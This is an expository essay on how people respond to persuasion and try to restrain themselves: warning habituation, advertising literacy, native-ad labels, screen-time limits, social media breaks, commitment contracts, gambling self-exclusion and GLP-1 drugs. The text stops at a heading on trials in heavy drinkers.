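Habituation works the same way for helpful stimuli as for harmful ones. Cookie notices are close to ideal for it because they are mild, frequent and nearly identical, and clicking "accept" opens the page with no visible consequence. Someone who smokes a pack a day and takes out each cigarette separately could see the warning on the packet 7,300 times in a year. Both notices should lose most of their effect early on, so neither consent law nor cigarette packet policy can rely on people reading them for long.

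Benway's experiments suggest that ignoring adverts can also make people miss useful information. The searchers who overlooked the banners missed information they were looking for. People who have learned to skip the parts of a page where adverts usually appear will probably also skip a health notice or a spending alert placed there. People will see a notice they have to dismiss before continuing, but after enough repetitions they can dismiss it without reading it.

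Public authorities can fight habituation as sellers do, by changing a warning's wording, picture or position. They are much slower, since a health ministry that wants new pictures on cigarette packets may need new regulations and has to give manufacturers time to print them. Showing fewer warnings would also help. A bank that queries every payment teaches its customers to click through, so they are more likely to stop and read if it queries only suspicious ones.

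## Does knowing the trick help? Persuasion knowledge and advertising literacy

Studies mostly find that understanding how adverts work makes people more critical of them, but often doesn't change what they do, because they don't notice the tactic in time or they want the product anyway. The lessons that have worked best made people see that an advert had fooled them, or made them angry at the company behind it.

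### What people know about persuasion

Friestad and Wright's model divides the knowledge a person brings to a sales pitch into knowledge of the topic, of the persuader (the "agent") and of persuasion itself. Suppose a dealer offers a used car at a price that expires tonight. A buyer with topic knowledge knows what similar cars cost. One with agent knowledge has heard that this dealer makes the same offer every week. One with persuasion knowledge may know nothing about cars or the dealer, but she recognizes that the deadline is meant to stop her from comparing prices.

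Once a car buyer recognizes a dealer's deadline as a sales tactic, she stops treating it as a fact about the price and starts treating it as evidence about the dealer, whose other claims she may trust less. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. Recognizing the tactic can also distract her from the car while she works out what the dealer is up to.

The lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change* include in persuasion knowledge beliefs about which tactics marketers use, how those tactics affect the mind, whether they work and whether they are appropriate. A shopper who thinks free samples are both effective and fair may take one without feeling tricked. Coping with persuasion therefore includes accepting an offer as well as resisting it.

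Eisend and Tarrahi's meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge led people to defend themselves more and to judge the marketer's actions less favourably, though the findings vary considerably. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson showed in four studies that using persuasion knowledge can also make a seller more credible. A buyer who knows that a money-back guarantee is costly for a bad firm to offer has good reason to trust a seller that offers one.

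How researchers prompt this knowledge may partly explain the usual result. According to *Priming Skepticism*, many studies use materials that focus on distrust, although people also know about tactics they trust and believe. If a study reminds people of dishonest salesmen and then finds them suspicious, that may not be good evidence of how they behave on an ordinary shopping trip. A lower opinion of an advert is also a weak measure of protection, since people often buy things whose adverts annoy them.

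### Why knowledge can fail at the moment of choice

People can know a tactic well and still not think of it when a seller uses it on them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that customers use their knowledge only if they infer that the salesperson may have a motive to persuade. That inference depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

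A shopper who is told that a jacket looks wonderful on her may be too busy checking the size, adding up the price and thinking of a polite reply to question the compliment. A friend who is only watching is more likely to wonder whether the shop assistant would have praised any jacket. In experiments, Campbell and Kirmani compared busy targets like the shopper with observers who had attention to spare. The targets rated the salesperson as more sincere, except when the salesperson's motive was so obvious that both groups saw it.

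The result is awkward for anyone who hopes that knowledge will protect people from engineered products. A lesson about advertising takes place in a classroom, where pupils have time to think and the teacher has already told them that someone is trying to persuade them. An app shows its offers to people who are tired, in a hurry or absorbed in something else. If a feed gives each item two seconds, a user who needs five seconds to work out who paid for it will rarely do so. (These times are invented.)

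A person can also spot the motive and still give in, as Mollie did at the slot machines in Las Vegas.

### Labels that few readers notice

Regulators often try to help people recognize adverts by labelling them. The hardest case is native advertising, in which a company pays for an item that looks like the news articles around it. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) ran two experiments on whether readers recognize such items as adverts, varying the wording and position of the label. Wang (2016) reported in *Some official evidence that many readers can't tell native ads from editorial* that only 17 of 242 readers (7 percent) did.

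Clear wording helped, but most readers still did not recognize the advert. Readers were seven times more likely to recognize it when the label used terms such as "advertising" or "sponsored content". If half of the readers had seen such terms, that ratio would mean that about 12 percent of that half recognized the advert, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the other half.

Labels in the middle or at the bottom of the page worked better than labels at the top, and eye movements suggested that this was because position affected whether readers looked at the label. Banner blindness may contribute. Even readers who notice a label may misunderstand it. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) cite several studies in which many people did not understand that "sponsored" meant someone had paid for the content.

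In the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, Wojdynski wondered whether recognition would change as native adverts became less novel. Amazeen describes a later experiment, which she and Wojdynski ran with a representative sample of 800 Americans, on the website of the watchdog Truth in Advertising. Fewer than 10 percent recognized a labelled native advert as commercial. The two studies used different people and materials, so they can't show a trend, but the later one gives no sign that readers had become better at recognizing these adverts.

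Labels do affect readers who notice them. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 57 data sets from 61 papers on disclosing sponsored content. Disclosure increased recognition, persuasion knowledge and resistance, and it lowered people's opinion of the brand and the credibility of the content. But the effect on a whole audience depends on how many people notice. If 8 percent of readers recognize an advert, and we generously assume that recognition halves its influence on them, the label reduces the advert's total influence by only 4 percent.

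A second problem is that publishers often choose the wording and position of the label. Wojdynski and Evans found that readers who recognized the advert generally thought worse of the brand and the publisher, so both have a reason to prefer a label that follows the rules but that few people see. Advertisers also gain clicks from the disguise. In field experiments, a native advert drew more clicks than an ordinary display advert in the same position because it looked more like the articles around it. Spending on native adverts roughly doubled from $17 billion in 2016 to $35 billion in 2018.

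### Children and influencers

Many school programmes in advertising literacy assume that children who understand what an advert is for will resist it. Esther Rozendaal and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Reconsidering Advertising Literacy as a Defense Against Advertising Effects* (2011). Much advertising for children works through fun and feeling and makes few claims they can examine. To use their knowledge, children have to stop in the middle of something enjoyable, recall what they know and apply it, and the mental skills this requires develop slowly. Rozendaal and colleagues therefore say a test of advertising literacy should measure three things: whether children understand advertising, whether they use that understanding while watching, and whether they have a critical attitude towards adverts in general. Applying a general attitude, such as "adverts are usually trying to get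 something from me", takes much less effort than analysing each advert.

Teenagers have more of these skills, but awareness alone does not seem to protect them either. *The centrality of food in Norwegian adolescents' life*, a study in which young people photographed food in their lives and discussed the pictures, reports that they feel surrounded by marketing. The girls feared that marketing tailored to them would affect what they ate. The researchers describe adolescents as susceptible to adverts for unhealthy food even though they know these adverts are especially eye-catching. Interviews like these can't measure how much adverts change what people eat, but they show that young people can distrust marketing and still expect it to influence them.

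Advertising is even harder to recognize when it comes from influencers, who promote products to their followers on social media. The Norwegian researchers observe that when viewers feel they have befriended the person on screen, advertising becomes harder to distinguish from social life and entertainment. A child who has learned to spot a commercial break on television may have no reason to apply that lesson to someone who seems like a friend. In *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain (2025) combined 135 experiments from 71 papers that compared influencers with other kinds of brand endorsement, and found that influencers significantly affect both how people engage with a brand and whether they buy.

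### Training that made people resist

Most people think adverts work on others more than on themselves, and people who feel immune have little reason to defend themselves. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this idea in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to distinguish adverts featuring a real expert on the product from those presenting a non-expert as an authority.

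In the first experiment, the lesson made the deceptive adverts less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. In the second, students applied it some days later, outside the laboratory, to adverts they had not seen in training. The third compared two ways of convincing students that they were vulnerable. Some students read that anyone can fall for a fake authority. Others judged an advert, and the researchers then pointed out that they had accepted its fake expert without question. This second group resisted the deceptive adverts most, while the general warning did little.

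Sagarin and colleagues concluded that people resist persuasion only if they believe both that the seller is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that the manipulation can work on them. But they measured students' opinions of adverts, so the experiments do not show whether anyone would have bought less.

Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa measured purchases. They observed that teenagers dislike being controlled by adults, and that ordinary health lessons are an attempt by adults to control them. In a first trial in 2016, about 500 eighth-graders in Texas, aged 13 or 14, read either standard material on healthy eating or an exposé of the food industry. The exposé portrayed companies as manipulators that tried to hook people on junk food and targeted very young children and the poor. Life & Letters' *We're Not Going to Eat It* (2016) reports that the exposé group chose 9 percent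 less junk food when the school's principal later offered a choice of snacks.

The second trial, published in 2019, tested whether the effect would last. After reading the exposé, pupils did an exercise called "Make It True", drawing and writing on images of food adverts to make them honest. One pupil wrote "He's doing it for money" over a picture of the rapper Drake promoting Sprite, according to The Counter's *Teen rebels reject junk food* (2019). The control group again had ordinary health education.

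The school then gave the researchers a log of every pupil's cafeteria purchases, so they did not have to rely on what teenagers said they ate. Over the remaining three months of the school year, boys in the exposé group bought 31 percent fewer unhealthy drinks and snacks than boys in the control group, according to Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing*. Both boys and girls in the exposé group also had a more negative gut reaction to junk food marketing.

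Girls' purchases did not differ between the two groups. The researchers suspect that the ordinary lesson also changed what girls bought, because it mentioned calories and so touched on pressure to be thin, but the data are also consistent with neither lesson having worked on girls. If neither lesson changed what girls bought, and boys and girls bought equal amounts, the fall across the whole year group would be about 15 percent. The log did not include what pupils ate at home or bought on the way home.

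*Wanting to matter and learning to care*, a 2024 review, argues that the message succeeded because it respected teenagers' wish for admiration by describing healthy eaters as independent thinkers who stand up to the junk food industry. Anti-smoking campaigns that exposed the tobacco industry appealed to the same wish.

### How long the effect lasts

A larger trial in Spain did not reproduce the fall in junk food. *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, adapted Bryan's method for 592 pupils aged 12 to 16 in three schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to the exposé or to a standard nutrition lesson. They cut the original 100 minutes over two days to a single 50-minute session, and asked pupils about their diet one week and three months later.

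The exposé did not reduce how much unhealthy food and drink pupils reported consuming. After a week, it had raised their reported fruit and vegetable intake by about a quarter of a portion a day relative to the other group, according to the researchers' model, but this gain had disappeared by three months. When asked why they ate junk food, pupils gave reasons that an exposé of the industry does not change. They mostly said that it tasted better, but they also mentioned friends and family gatherings, and some described a sense of addiction.

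The two trials differ in too many ways to show why only one of them changed what pupils ate. The Spanish researchers' preferred explanation is that their lesson was shorter. Their trial also relied on self-reports, which are less accurate than a cafeteria log and may have hidden a real change. The main Spanish analysis pooled boys and girls, which would dilute an effect that exists only in boys. The Texas result may also have been partly luck. Repeating the full two-day lesson in many schools, with purchase records, would help settle the question.

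| Training | What it added to plain information | What changed | Longest measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagarin and colleagues | Proof that a deceptive advert had fooled the student | Opinions of adverts | Some days |
| Bryan and colleagues, two sessions | Anger at manipulation, and practice in rewriting adverts | Boys' purchases of junk food | Three months |
| Spanish trial, one session | The same material in half the time | Reported fruit and vegetables, but not junk food | One week, gone by three months |

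Both lessons that worked gave people a reason to use what they knew. Bryan's lesson also asked them to practise on the kind of advert they would meet again, which may help them recall it when they are busy. Three months is short compared with the years a teenager will spend seeing such adverts, and these trials were too small to prompt a response from companies. If a national programme cut a drinks company's sales, the company could advertise its product as the rebel's choice, and teachers would need a new lesson.

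## Can people restrain themselves? Screen-time tools, abstinence, commitment devices and self-exclusion

Tools for self-restraint work for many of the people who use them. In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, those who could set binding limits on their phone use spent 16 percent less time on social media for three months. But few people seek out such tools, many stop using them, and people who don't foresee their own lapses in self-control have no reason to want them.

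### Planning to stop and not stopping

Economists usually model this problem with a simpler relative of Schelling-era hyperbolic discounting, the beta-delta model. David Laibson used it in 1997 to study saving, and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used it in 1999 to study procrastination. On any day t, a person values the present and future as

U = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …]

where u(t) is how good or bad day t feels. Delta (δ) is ordinary patience, which makes each further day count slightly less. Beta (β) is an additional discount on everything that isn't happening today. Someone with a β of 1 sticks to their plans. Someone with a β below 1 has present bias. They can choose sensibly between next Tuesday and next Wednesday, because β shrinks both equally, but they lean towards today whenever today is one of the options.

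Suppose a man wants to give up a mobile game. Quitting causes him 60 units of discomfort that day and brings 100 units of benefit afterwards. He gives everything after today half the weight he gives today (β = 0.5) and, for simplicity, doesn't discount the future any further (δ = 1). Quitting today is worth −60 + 0.5 × 100, or −10, so he keeps playing. Quitting tomorrow puts both the discomfort and the benefits in the future, so it is worth 0.5 × (−60 + 100), or 20, and he plans to do that. The next day the calculation is the same, so he can sincerely plan to quit every day for years and never do it.

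Whether he accepts help depends on what he believes about himself. If he is naive, he thinks that his β will be 1 from tomorrow, so he expects quitting to be worth 40 to him then and is sure he will quit. A friend's offer to hold his money and keep it if he plays tomorrow therefore seems useless to him, and a small fee or a tedious form is enough to make him refuse.

A woman with the same β who knows her own weakness (economists call her sophisticated) expects to value quitting at −10 tomorrow and to back out. A penalty of 11, felt as soon as she plays, would be enough to make her quit. That penalty is worth up to 20 to her today, because she won't quit without it. Demand for commitment devices therefore comes from people who recognize their bias, and they are not necessarily the most biased.

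A person who is only partly aware of the problem can end up worse off than either of them. If the man believes his β is 0.55, he expects quitting to be worth −5 tomorrow and thinks a penalty of 7 for playing will be enough to make him quit. When the day comes, quitting is worth −10, which is worse than the penalty, so he plays and incurs it.

### Limits people set for themselves

The most informative test of these ideas on phones is Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021). In spring 2020 they recruited adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that gave no hint of the subject, and asked them to install an Android app that recorded their screen time. They tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. The 1,933 people in the main analysis completed every survey and kept the app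 throughout.

The researchers let a randomly chosen 60 percent of participants set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When time ran out the app closed, though many users could extend the limit after a wait. Nobody was required or paid to set a limit, yet 89 percent set limits tight enough to restrict their use, and 78 percent still had them in the final three weeks. Use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks and was still down 19 minutes a day in the last week.

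In a separate random draw, a quarter of participants received an offer of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use during one three-week period. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the unpaid group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that a person who uses an app less this month wants it less next month.

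Together, the two results give an estimate of how much use comes from weak self-control. In the researchers' model, use in each period builds a habit that partly carries over into the next. Temptation makes people act as if each minute were worth more than they would have judged in advance. Removing temptation directly cuts use by about 22 minutes, the reduction that the limits achieved. Lower use then weakens the habit, which cuts use further. Once the habit has fully adjusted, the estimated total reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use.

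The 22-minute figure was measured, but the 48-minute figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how fast habits fade. The experiment also began in the first weeks of the pandemic, when most participants said they were using their phones more. Some of the assumptions probably make the 48-minute estimate too low. One is that the limits removed all temptation, although participants often extended them.

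Those extensions removed much of the benefit. If people had kept strictly to the limits they chose, they would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level, instead of 22. About 12 of those 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, so total phone use fell by only about 10 minutes a day. The payments caused no detectable shift of this kind, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

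Participants were partly aware of their weakness. The average member of the limit group would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, and 58 percent would give up at least some money. People without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just told them their past use. Participants also understood that cutting back would get easier with practice, and they predicted the lasting effect of the payments quite well. But when the researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance, hardly anyone started cutting back early to make the later cut easier.

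### Why the tools already on the phone do less

Apple and Google build time limits into their phones, and most large platforms have something similar. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that people rarely use these tools, partly because they are deep in the settings menus. About 5 percent of those who completed the experiment's first survey already used another app to limit their phone use. The surveys asked people how much time they wanted to spend on each app and prompted them to enter that number. The researchers expect that simply offering the feature, without this guidance, would have had a smaller effect.

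Most built-in tools also let the user dismiss a limit as soon as it takes effect, when temptation is strongest. But if nobody can lift the limit, people who need the app for a good reason may abandon the tool. The brief proposes a delay as a compromise. If the craving passes quickly, someone who must wait two minutes for more Instagram is deciding about the near future rather than the present, so β no longer favours the app as strongly. Some commercial tools, such as One Sec and ScreenZen, similarly insert a pause before an app opens. The experiment randomly assigned waits of zero, two, five or twenty minutes, or no extension at all, but the comparison between them is left to a separate paper, and the brief calls the right amount of friction an open question.

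Phone makers decide how strict other developers' screen-time tools can be. The experiment included only Android users because Apple's system did not then let outside developers build the same limits. It was also too small to show how a social media company would respond if a large share of its users set binding limits.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

A more drastic approach is to block the internet on the phone and leave calls and texts. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to do this for two weeks with a blocking app. Participants could still go online with a laptop or tablet. One randomly chosen group blocked the internet for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so the second group served as a comparison for the first.

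Of the 467 people who agreed, 266 set up the block and only 119, about a quarter, kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. They were an unusually willing group. On a seven-point scale, 83 percent had rated their motivation to use their phones less at five or higher, and 79 percent said they felt highly capable of doing it. The researchers paid everyone whether or not they complied, so participants had no financial reason to persist.

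Average screen time in the first group still fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Two weeks after the block ended, it was back up to 265, reversing about two thirds of the reduction. The group's average score on a seven-point mental health index rose from 4.58 to 5.22 during the block, while the waiting group's stayed at about 4.5. The first group also did better on a computer test of sustained attention, by roughly the amount people lose in ten years of ageing.

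Castelo and colleagues add that the effect on symptoms of depression was larger than the average effect of antidepressants, but warn that clinical trials involve very different people. The comparison should be discounted further because everyone knew the study was about phones and well-being, and the waiting group got no substitute treatment that might have raised its hopes. The main analysis left out people who missed a survey, and those who dropped out had started with worse mental health and weaker attention than those who stayed. The effect on the attention test is harder to explain by hope alone, though it was about half the size of the effect on depression.

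### Does a break from social media make people feel better?

If a break from social media reliably made people happier, that might encourage them to quit for good. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether it does, and they disagree sharply about what the results show overall.

*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies with 4,674 people and found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. Longer breaks did no better than shorter ones. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 articles with 5,544 people and found that well-being improved by 0.17 standard deviations. If well-being follows a bell curve, about 57 percent of people who cut back would feel better than the average person who didn't.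 A preprint from June 2026, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, combined 35 studies with 7,160 people and also found benefits, the largest for general well-being.

| Review | Studies it accepted | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemahieu and colleagues | Experiments in which adults gave up one or more platforms completely; some compared people only with themselves | Positive mood, negative mood, life satisfaction | No significant effect |
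| Burnell and colleagues | Randomized trials of cutting down or stopping, in students and other adults | Any measure of subjective well-being, including depressive symptoms | 0.17 better |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | Randomized experiments with at least 24 hours of restriction | Depression, anxiety, stress, fear of missing out, well-being | 0.14 to 0.36 better, by outcome |

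The reviews addressed somewhat different questions. Lemahieu and colleagues left out every study in which people only cut down, and they did not count symptoms of depression or anxiety. They also excluded a trial of people who already had such symptoms and blamed social media for them, because they were studying the general population. With only ten studies, a non-significant result is also compatible with a small benefit.

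The length of a break from social media may matter too. A review by the psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect no different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed his data after removing seven studies that did not ask people to cut down or stop. Breaks shorter than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 standard deviations, and breaks of a week or longer improved it by 0.156. Thrul and colleagues suggested that about three weeks might be ideal. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a polemical blog post on the same review, attributes the pattern to withdrawal. It argues that people feel restless and cut off for the first few days and benefit only later, so an average across all lengths hides both effects.

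The blog's own breakdown of Ferguson's figures fits another explanation at least as well, that what the researchers asked seems to matter more than how long the break lasted. Among the studies that measured depression or anxiety, the average benefit was 0.25 for one-week breaks and 0.27 for longer ones, so length made almost no difference. The single-day studies measured neither symptom. They asked about things like satisfaction with the day, and their average was negative. One-week studies that measured only general well-being were also negative. Each of these groups contains only three to seven studies.

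Long breaks don't always help either. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes an experiment in which abstaining for up to four weeks did not improve daily well-being or loneliness, and another in which students who limited themselves to ten minutes a day for nine weeks had no change in well-being or grades.

Some of the best evidence comes from studies that paid people to deactivate their accounts, because researchers can check whether participants stayed away. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues reports two of these studies. In the first, four weeks without Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In the later, larger study, an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05. With a gain of 0.05, about 52 percent of those who left would score above the average of those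 who stayed. Allcott and colleagues' own limit and payment groups gained 0.04 and 0.09, mostly in concentration, and the 0.04 could easily have been chance.

The average benefit of a short break is therefore probably real but small. It may be larger for symptoms of depression, but participants know they have given up Instagram, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. The 2026 preprint estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could ease 17.5 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. Most of its trials lasted one to three weeks and involved people of college age, so they are weak evidence for a worldwide estimate.

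People may also do better by cutting down than by stopping. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some participants gave up their smartphones for a week and others used theirs an hour less a day. Both groups improved, but four months later those who had only cut down showed the stronger and steadier gains. People can keep up an hour less a day, but hardly anyone gives up their phone for good. However, the trial relied on participants' own reports of their phone use, which are often wrong.

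### Money at stake

A limit that a user can extend is easy to break. A deposit contract is harder to break, because people lose their own money if they fail. The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested one in the Philippines (*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, 2010). A bank offered smokers a savings account for six months, after which they took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise the bank gave it to charity.

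Most smokers turned the offer down. Those who received it were nonetheless more likely to pass the test at six months than smokers who did not, and they were still ahead in a surprise test after a year, when they no longer had any money at stake. The researchers counted everyone who received the offer, including the many who refused it, so the gain can't simply reflect the determination of those who signed. But this way of counting also shows why low take-up matters. If one smoker in five signs, and the contract makes a quarter of the signers quit, quitting rises by only five percentage points among all those who got the offer. (These numbers are invented.)

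Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) shows that people often break commitment contracts they have chosen for themselves. John worked with a Philippine bank that let customers choose a schedule of regular savings deposits and the penalty they would pay if they fell behind. Average savings rose, but most of the people who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John thinks many of them chose penalties too weak to hold them to the schedule. Customers who seemed most aware of their own present bias were less likely to sign up, perhaps because they could see that the contract wouldn't work on them.

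Companies that sell such contracts have no obvious reason to discourage weak ones. If a company keeps the penalties, it earns most from customers who are confident enough to sign but not disciplined enough to succeed, and an optimizer could find them as easily as it finds people who click on late-night reminders. Sending the money to charity is safer. Penalties could also start high or rise after the first failure, but higher penalties would drive away more people and hurt those who still fail.

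According to Allcott and colleagues, the phone limits had much higher take-up than almost any commitment device economists had studied. The limits were free, took effect the next morning, and let users escape them after a short wait. These features make a tool popular but also limit its strength.

### Gamblers who ask to be kept out

Self-exclusion from gambling is the strictest form of self-restraint in wide use, because gamblers who have signed up can't simply change their minds when they want to gamble. Early schemes covered one casino or one website, so people who had excluded themselves from one could still gamble at another. National registers fixed that by applying a single request to many companies.

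GAMSTOP is Britain's self-exclusion register for online gambling. Users choose a ban of six months, one year or five years and cannot lift it early. Since 2020 the Gambling Commission has required every online company it licenses to take part, and hundreds of thousands of people have signed up. Sweden opened its register, Spelpaus, in 2019 along with its new licensing system. People can exclude themselves for one, three or six months or indefinitely, and the ban covers licensed online gambling and gambling in physical venues that require customers to identify themselves. Companies must check the register before sending anyone direct advertising.

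Signing up for self-exclusion takes a few minutes, and a gambler can do it right after a heavy loss, when regret is strongest. In the beta-delta model, quitting requires the smallest sacrifice at that point, because the person has no money left or no wish to play, and the ban holds when the wish returns. The gambler also doesn't have to guess how large a penalty would be enough to stop them.

One main weakness of self-exclusion schemes is that a licensed company may fail to recognize an excluded customer. GAMSTOP matches personal details such as names, addresses and email addresses, so it may miss a person who opens an account with altered details or a relative's. Gambling companies in Sweden normally check identity electronically against a national personal number, so altering a name doesn't work, but an excluded person can still borrow a partner's login.

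The larger gap is the unlicensed market. A register binds only companies that answer to the regulator, and a casino licensed on a distant island may never check it. Some websites that earn commission by sending players to such casinos publish lists of sites "not on GAMSTOP" or, in Swedish, "without Spelpaus". These phrases mean nothing to ordinary gamblers but attract people who have excluded themselves and now want to play, so the people who search for them are the customers most likely to lose heavily. They are also more valuable to unlicensed casinos because licensed companies no longer compete for them.

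The sellers' response to a countermeasure is unusually easy to see here, and it is the one Akerlof and Shiller would expect. Regulators can make it harder to return to gambling by blocking websites, pressing banks to refuse payments and pursuing the people who advertise unlicensed casinos. Some banks also let customers block gambling payments from their own cards. These blocks don't depend on the casino's cooperation, although a player can get around them with another card or cryptocurrency.

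The number of people on a self-exclusion register is weak evidence of how much less they gamble. People sign up when things are at their worst, and many would gamble less in the following months anyway, if only because they had run out of money. Researchers can hardly turn away half of those who ask to be excluded to get a comparison group. Bank records of excluded people's spending on licensed and unlicensed sites over the whole length of their ban would be more useful evidence.

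### Who takes up the tools, and who doesn't

Heavy users benefit from limits, at least when someone helps set them up. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the effects on addiction and well-being were more positive for people who scored higher on addiction at the start and said they wanted to cut down. This contradicts the worry that only people with mild problems use such tools. But all of these people had agreed to install a tracking app and answer surveys for three months, and the dropouts in the blocking study already had worse mental health, so the results may leave out the people in the most trouble.

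Others have little to gain from limits. About 42 percent of participants in the limit experiment had no wish to change how much they used their phones. The study's model suggests that weak self-control added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A strict limit for everyone would bother people who barely benefit from it, which is the best argument for letting people choose their own.

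Voluntary tools work less well for teenagers. Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may show little demand for tools that hold them to those views. Schools that lock phones in pouches during the day restrict use whether or not pupils want the limit.

Restraint can also cut people off from their friends. The 2026 brief discusses research by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues on people who would prefer that a platform didn't exist but stay on it because everyone they know is there. Such a person may have perfect self-control and still spend two hours a day on a feed. An app blocker would only shut them out of their friends' conversations, so they would be right to refuse it.

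Governments could raise take-up by turning limits on by default and letting users remove them. A bill introduced in the United States Senate in 2019 would have required social media companies to limit every user to 30 minutes a day by default. The brief suggests default limits or regular prompts to set one. Many people might accept them, since 89 percent set limits when a survey guided them, while 5 percent had found a limiting app for themselves. But users can dismiss a default in a second, and the companies would design the screen that asks whether to keep it.

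## Can the drive itself be changed? GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs, first prescribed for diabetes and now also for weight loss, weaken cravings, whereas commitment devices only make them harder to act on. The drugs clearly reduce appetite. Three small trials suggest that they also reduce heavy drinking, and the evidence on smoking is mixed. When people stop taking the drugs, their food spending and body weight mostly return towards their old levels.

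### From the gut to the brain

GLP-1 is a hormone that the intestine releases after a meal. It normally disappears from the blood within minutes. GLP-1 drugs activate the same receptors for much longer, and an injection of semaglutide (Ozempic or Wegovy) lasts about a week. Tirzepatide (Mounjaro or Zepbound) also mimics a second gut hormone.

The drugs slow stomach emptying, so the stomach stays stretched for longer and people feel full sooner. The review *For Weight Loss* attributes this mainly to receptors on nerves in the gut, including the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the stomach to the brainstem. Much of the detail about this route comes from studies in rodents.

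Semaglutide does not easily cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules out of the brain. It gets in through a few regions where the barrier is weak, according to *Neurobiological Mechanisms and Therapeutic Potential of Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists*. In the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, it activates neurons that promote fullness and inhibits neurons that drive eating.

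The idea that the drugs also act on reward depends more on animal research. When GLP-1 acts on the dopamine system in animals, they eat less of the tasty food but as much bland chow as before. The effect in people appears less selective. In *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, people on tirzepatide ate 72 percent fewer calories at lunch after six weeks than at the start. Their intake of fat, protein and carbohydrate fell by similar proportions, and the researchers detected no selective change in which foods people preferred.

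*Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Brucar, Miller and Volkow, 2026) reviews 37 brain-imaging studies in people. Many found that reward areas responded less to rich food soon after treatment began. In one experiment, researchers first gave volunteers a substance that blocks the GLP-1 receptor, and most of the drug's effects on the brain disappeared, which is good evidence that the drug acts through this receptor in people too.

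But the weaker response to food often faded. With exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, it appeared after about ten days and was gone by 16 weeks, although people kept losing weight. A weaker response to food therefore can't fully explain the weight loss. Several of the studies also had fewer than 15 people per group, so chance may explain some of their disagreements.

Several studies found less activity in reward areas while people waited for food and more while they ate it. This may mean that the drugs reduce wanting without reducing liking, a distinction Robinson and Berridge draw for addictive drugs. *Curbing the appetites and restoring the capacity for satisfaction* (Krupa, 2025) describes a mouse experiment that fits this only in part. Semaglutide reduced the animals' appetite and raised their dopamine activity while they collected sugar, but did not change it at the signal that sugar was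 coming, where less wanting should have shown up.

### What users buy

Sylvia Hristakeva, Jūra Liaukonytė and Leo Feler studied how GLP-1 drugs affect shopping, using a panel of about 150,000 American households that record their purchases. Dairy Processing's *GLP-1 users spending less on groceries* describes an early version of the study. The researchers surveyed the panel about the drugs four times between October 2023 and July 2024. Their sample of 22,712 households included 2,623 with at least one user. They compared the spending of these households with that of similar households without a user, from six months before someone started the drug to six months after.

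Within six months, the users' households were spending 5.3 percent less on groceries. Spending on savoury snacks and fast food fell by more. Spending rose in a few categories, most of all yogurt, then fresh fruit, nutrition bars and meat snacks.

The 5.3 percent fall is for whole households, so the user's own eating probably changed more. If the user accounts for a third of the food bill and nobody else changes, spending on the user's food has fallen by about 16 percent. Some of the fall may come from resolve, since people who start a weight-loss drug have usually decided to eat less. Comparing their households with similar ones can't rule this out.

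About a third of users stopped taking the drug during the study. Their food spending returned to its earlier level, and their baskets became slightly less healthy than before they started, partly because they bought more candy and chocolate. This suggests that the drug caused much of the earlier change in their shopping, although some people may have stopped taking it because their resolve had already failed.

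### Three trials in heavy drinkers

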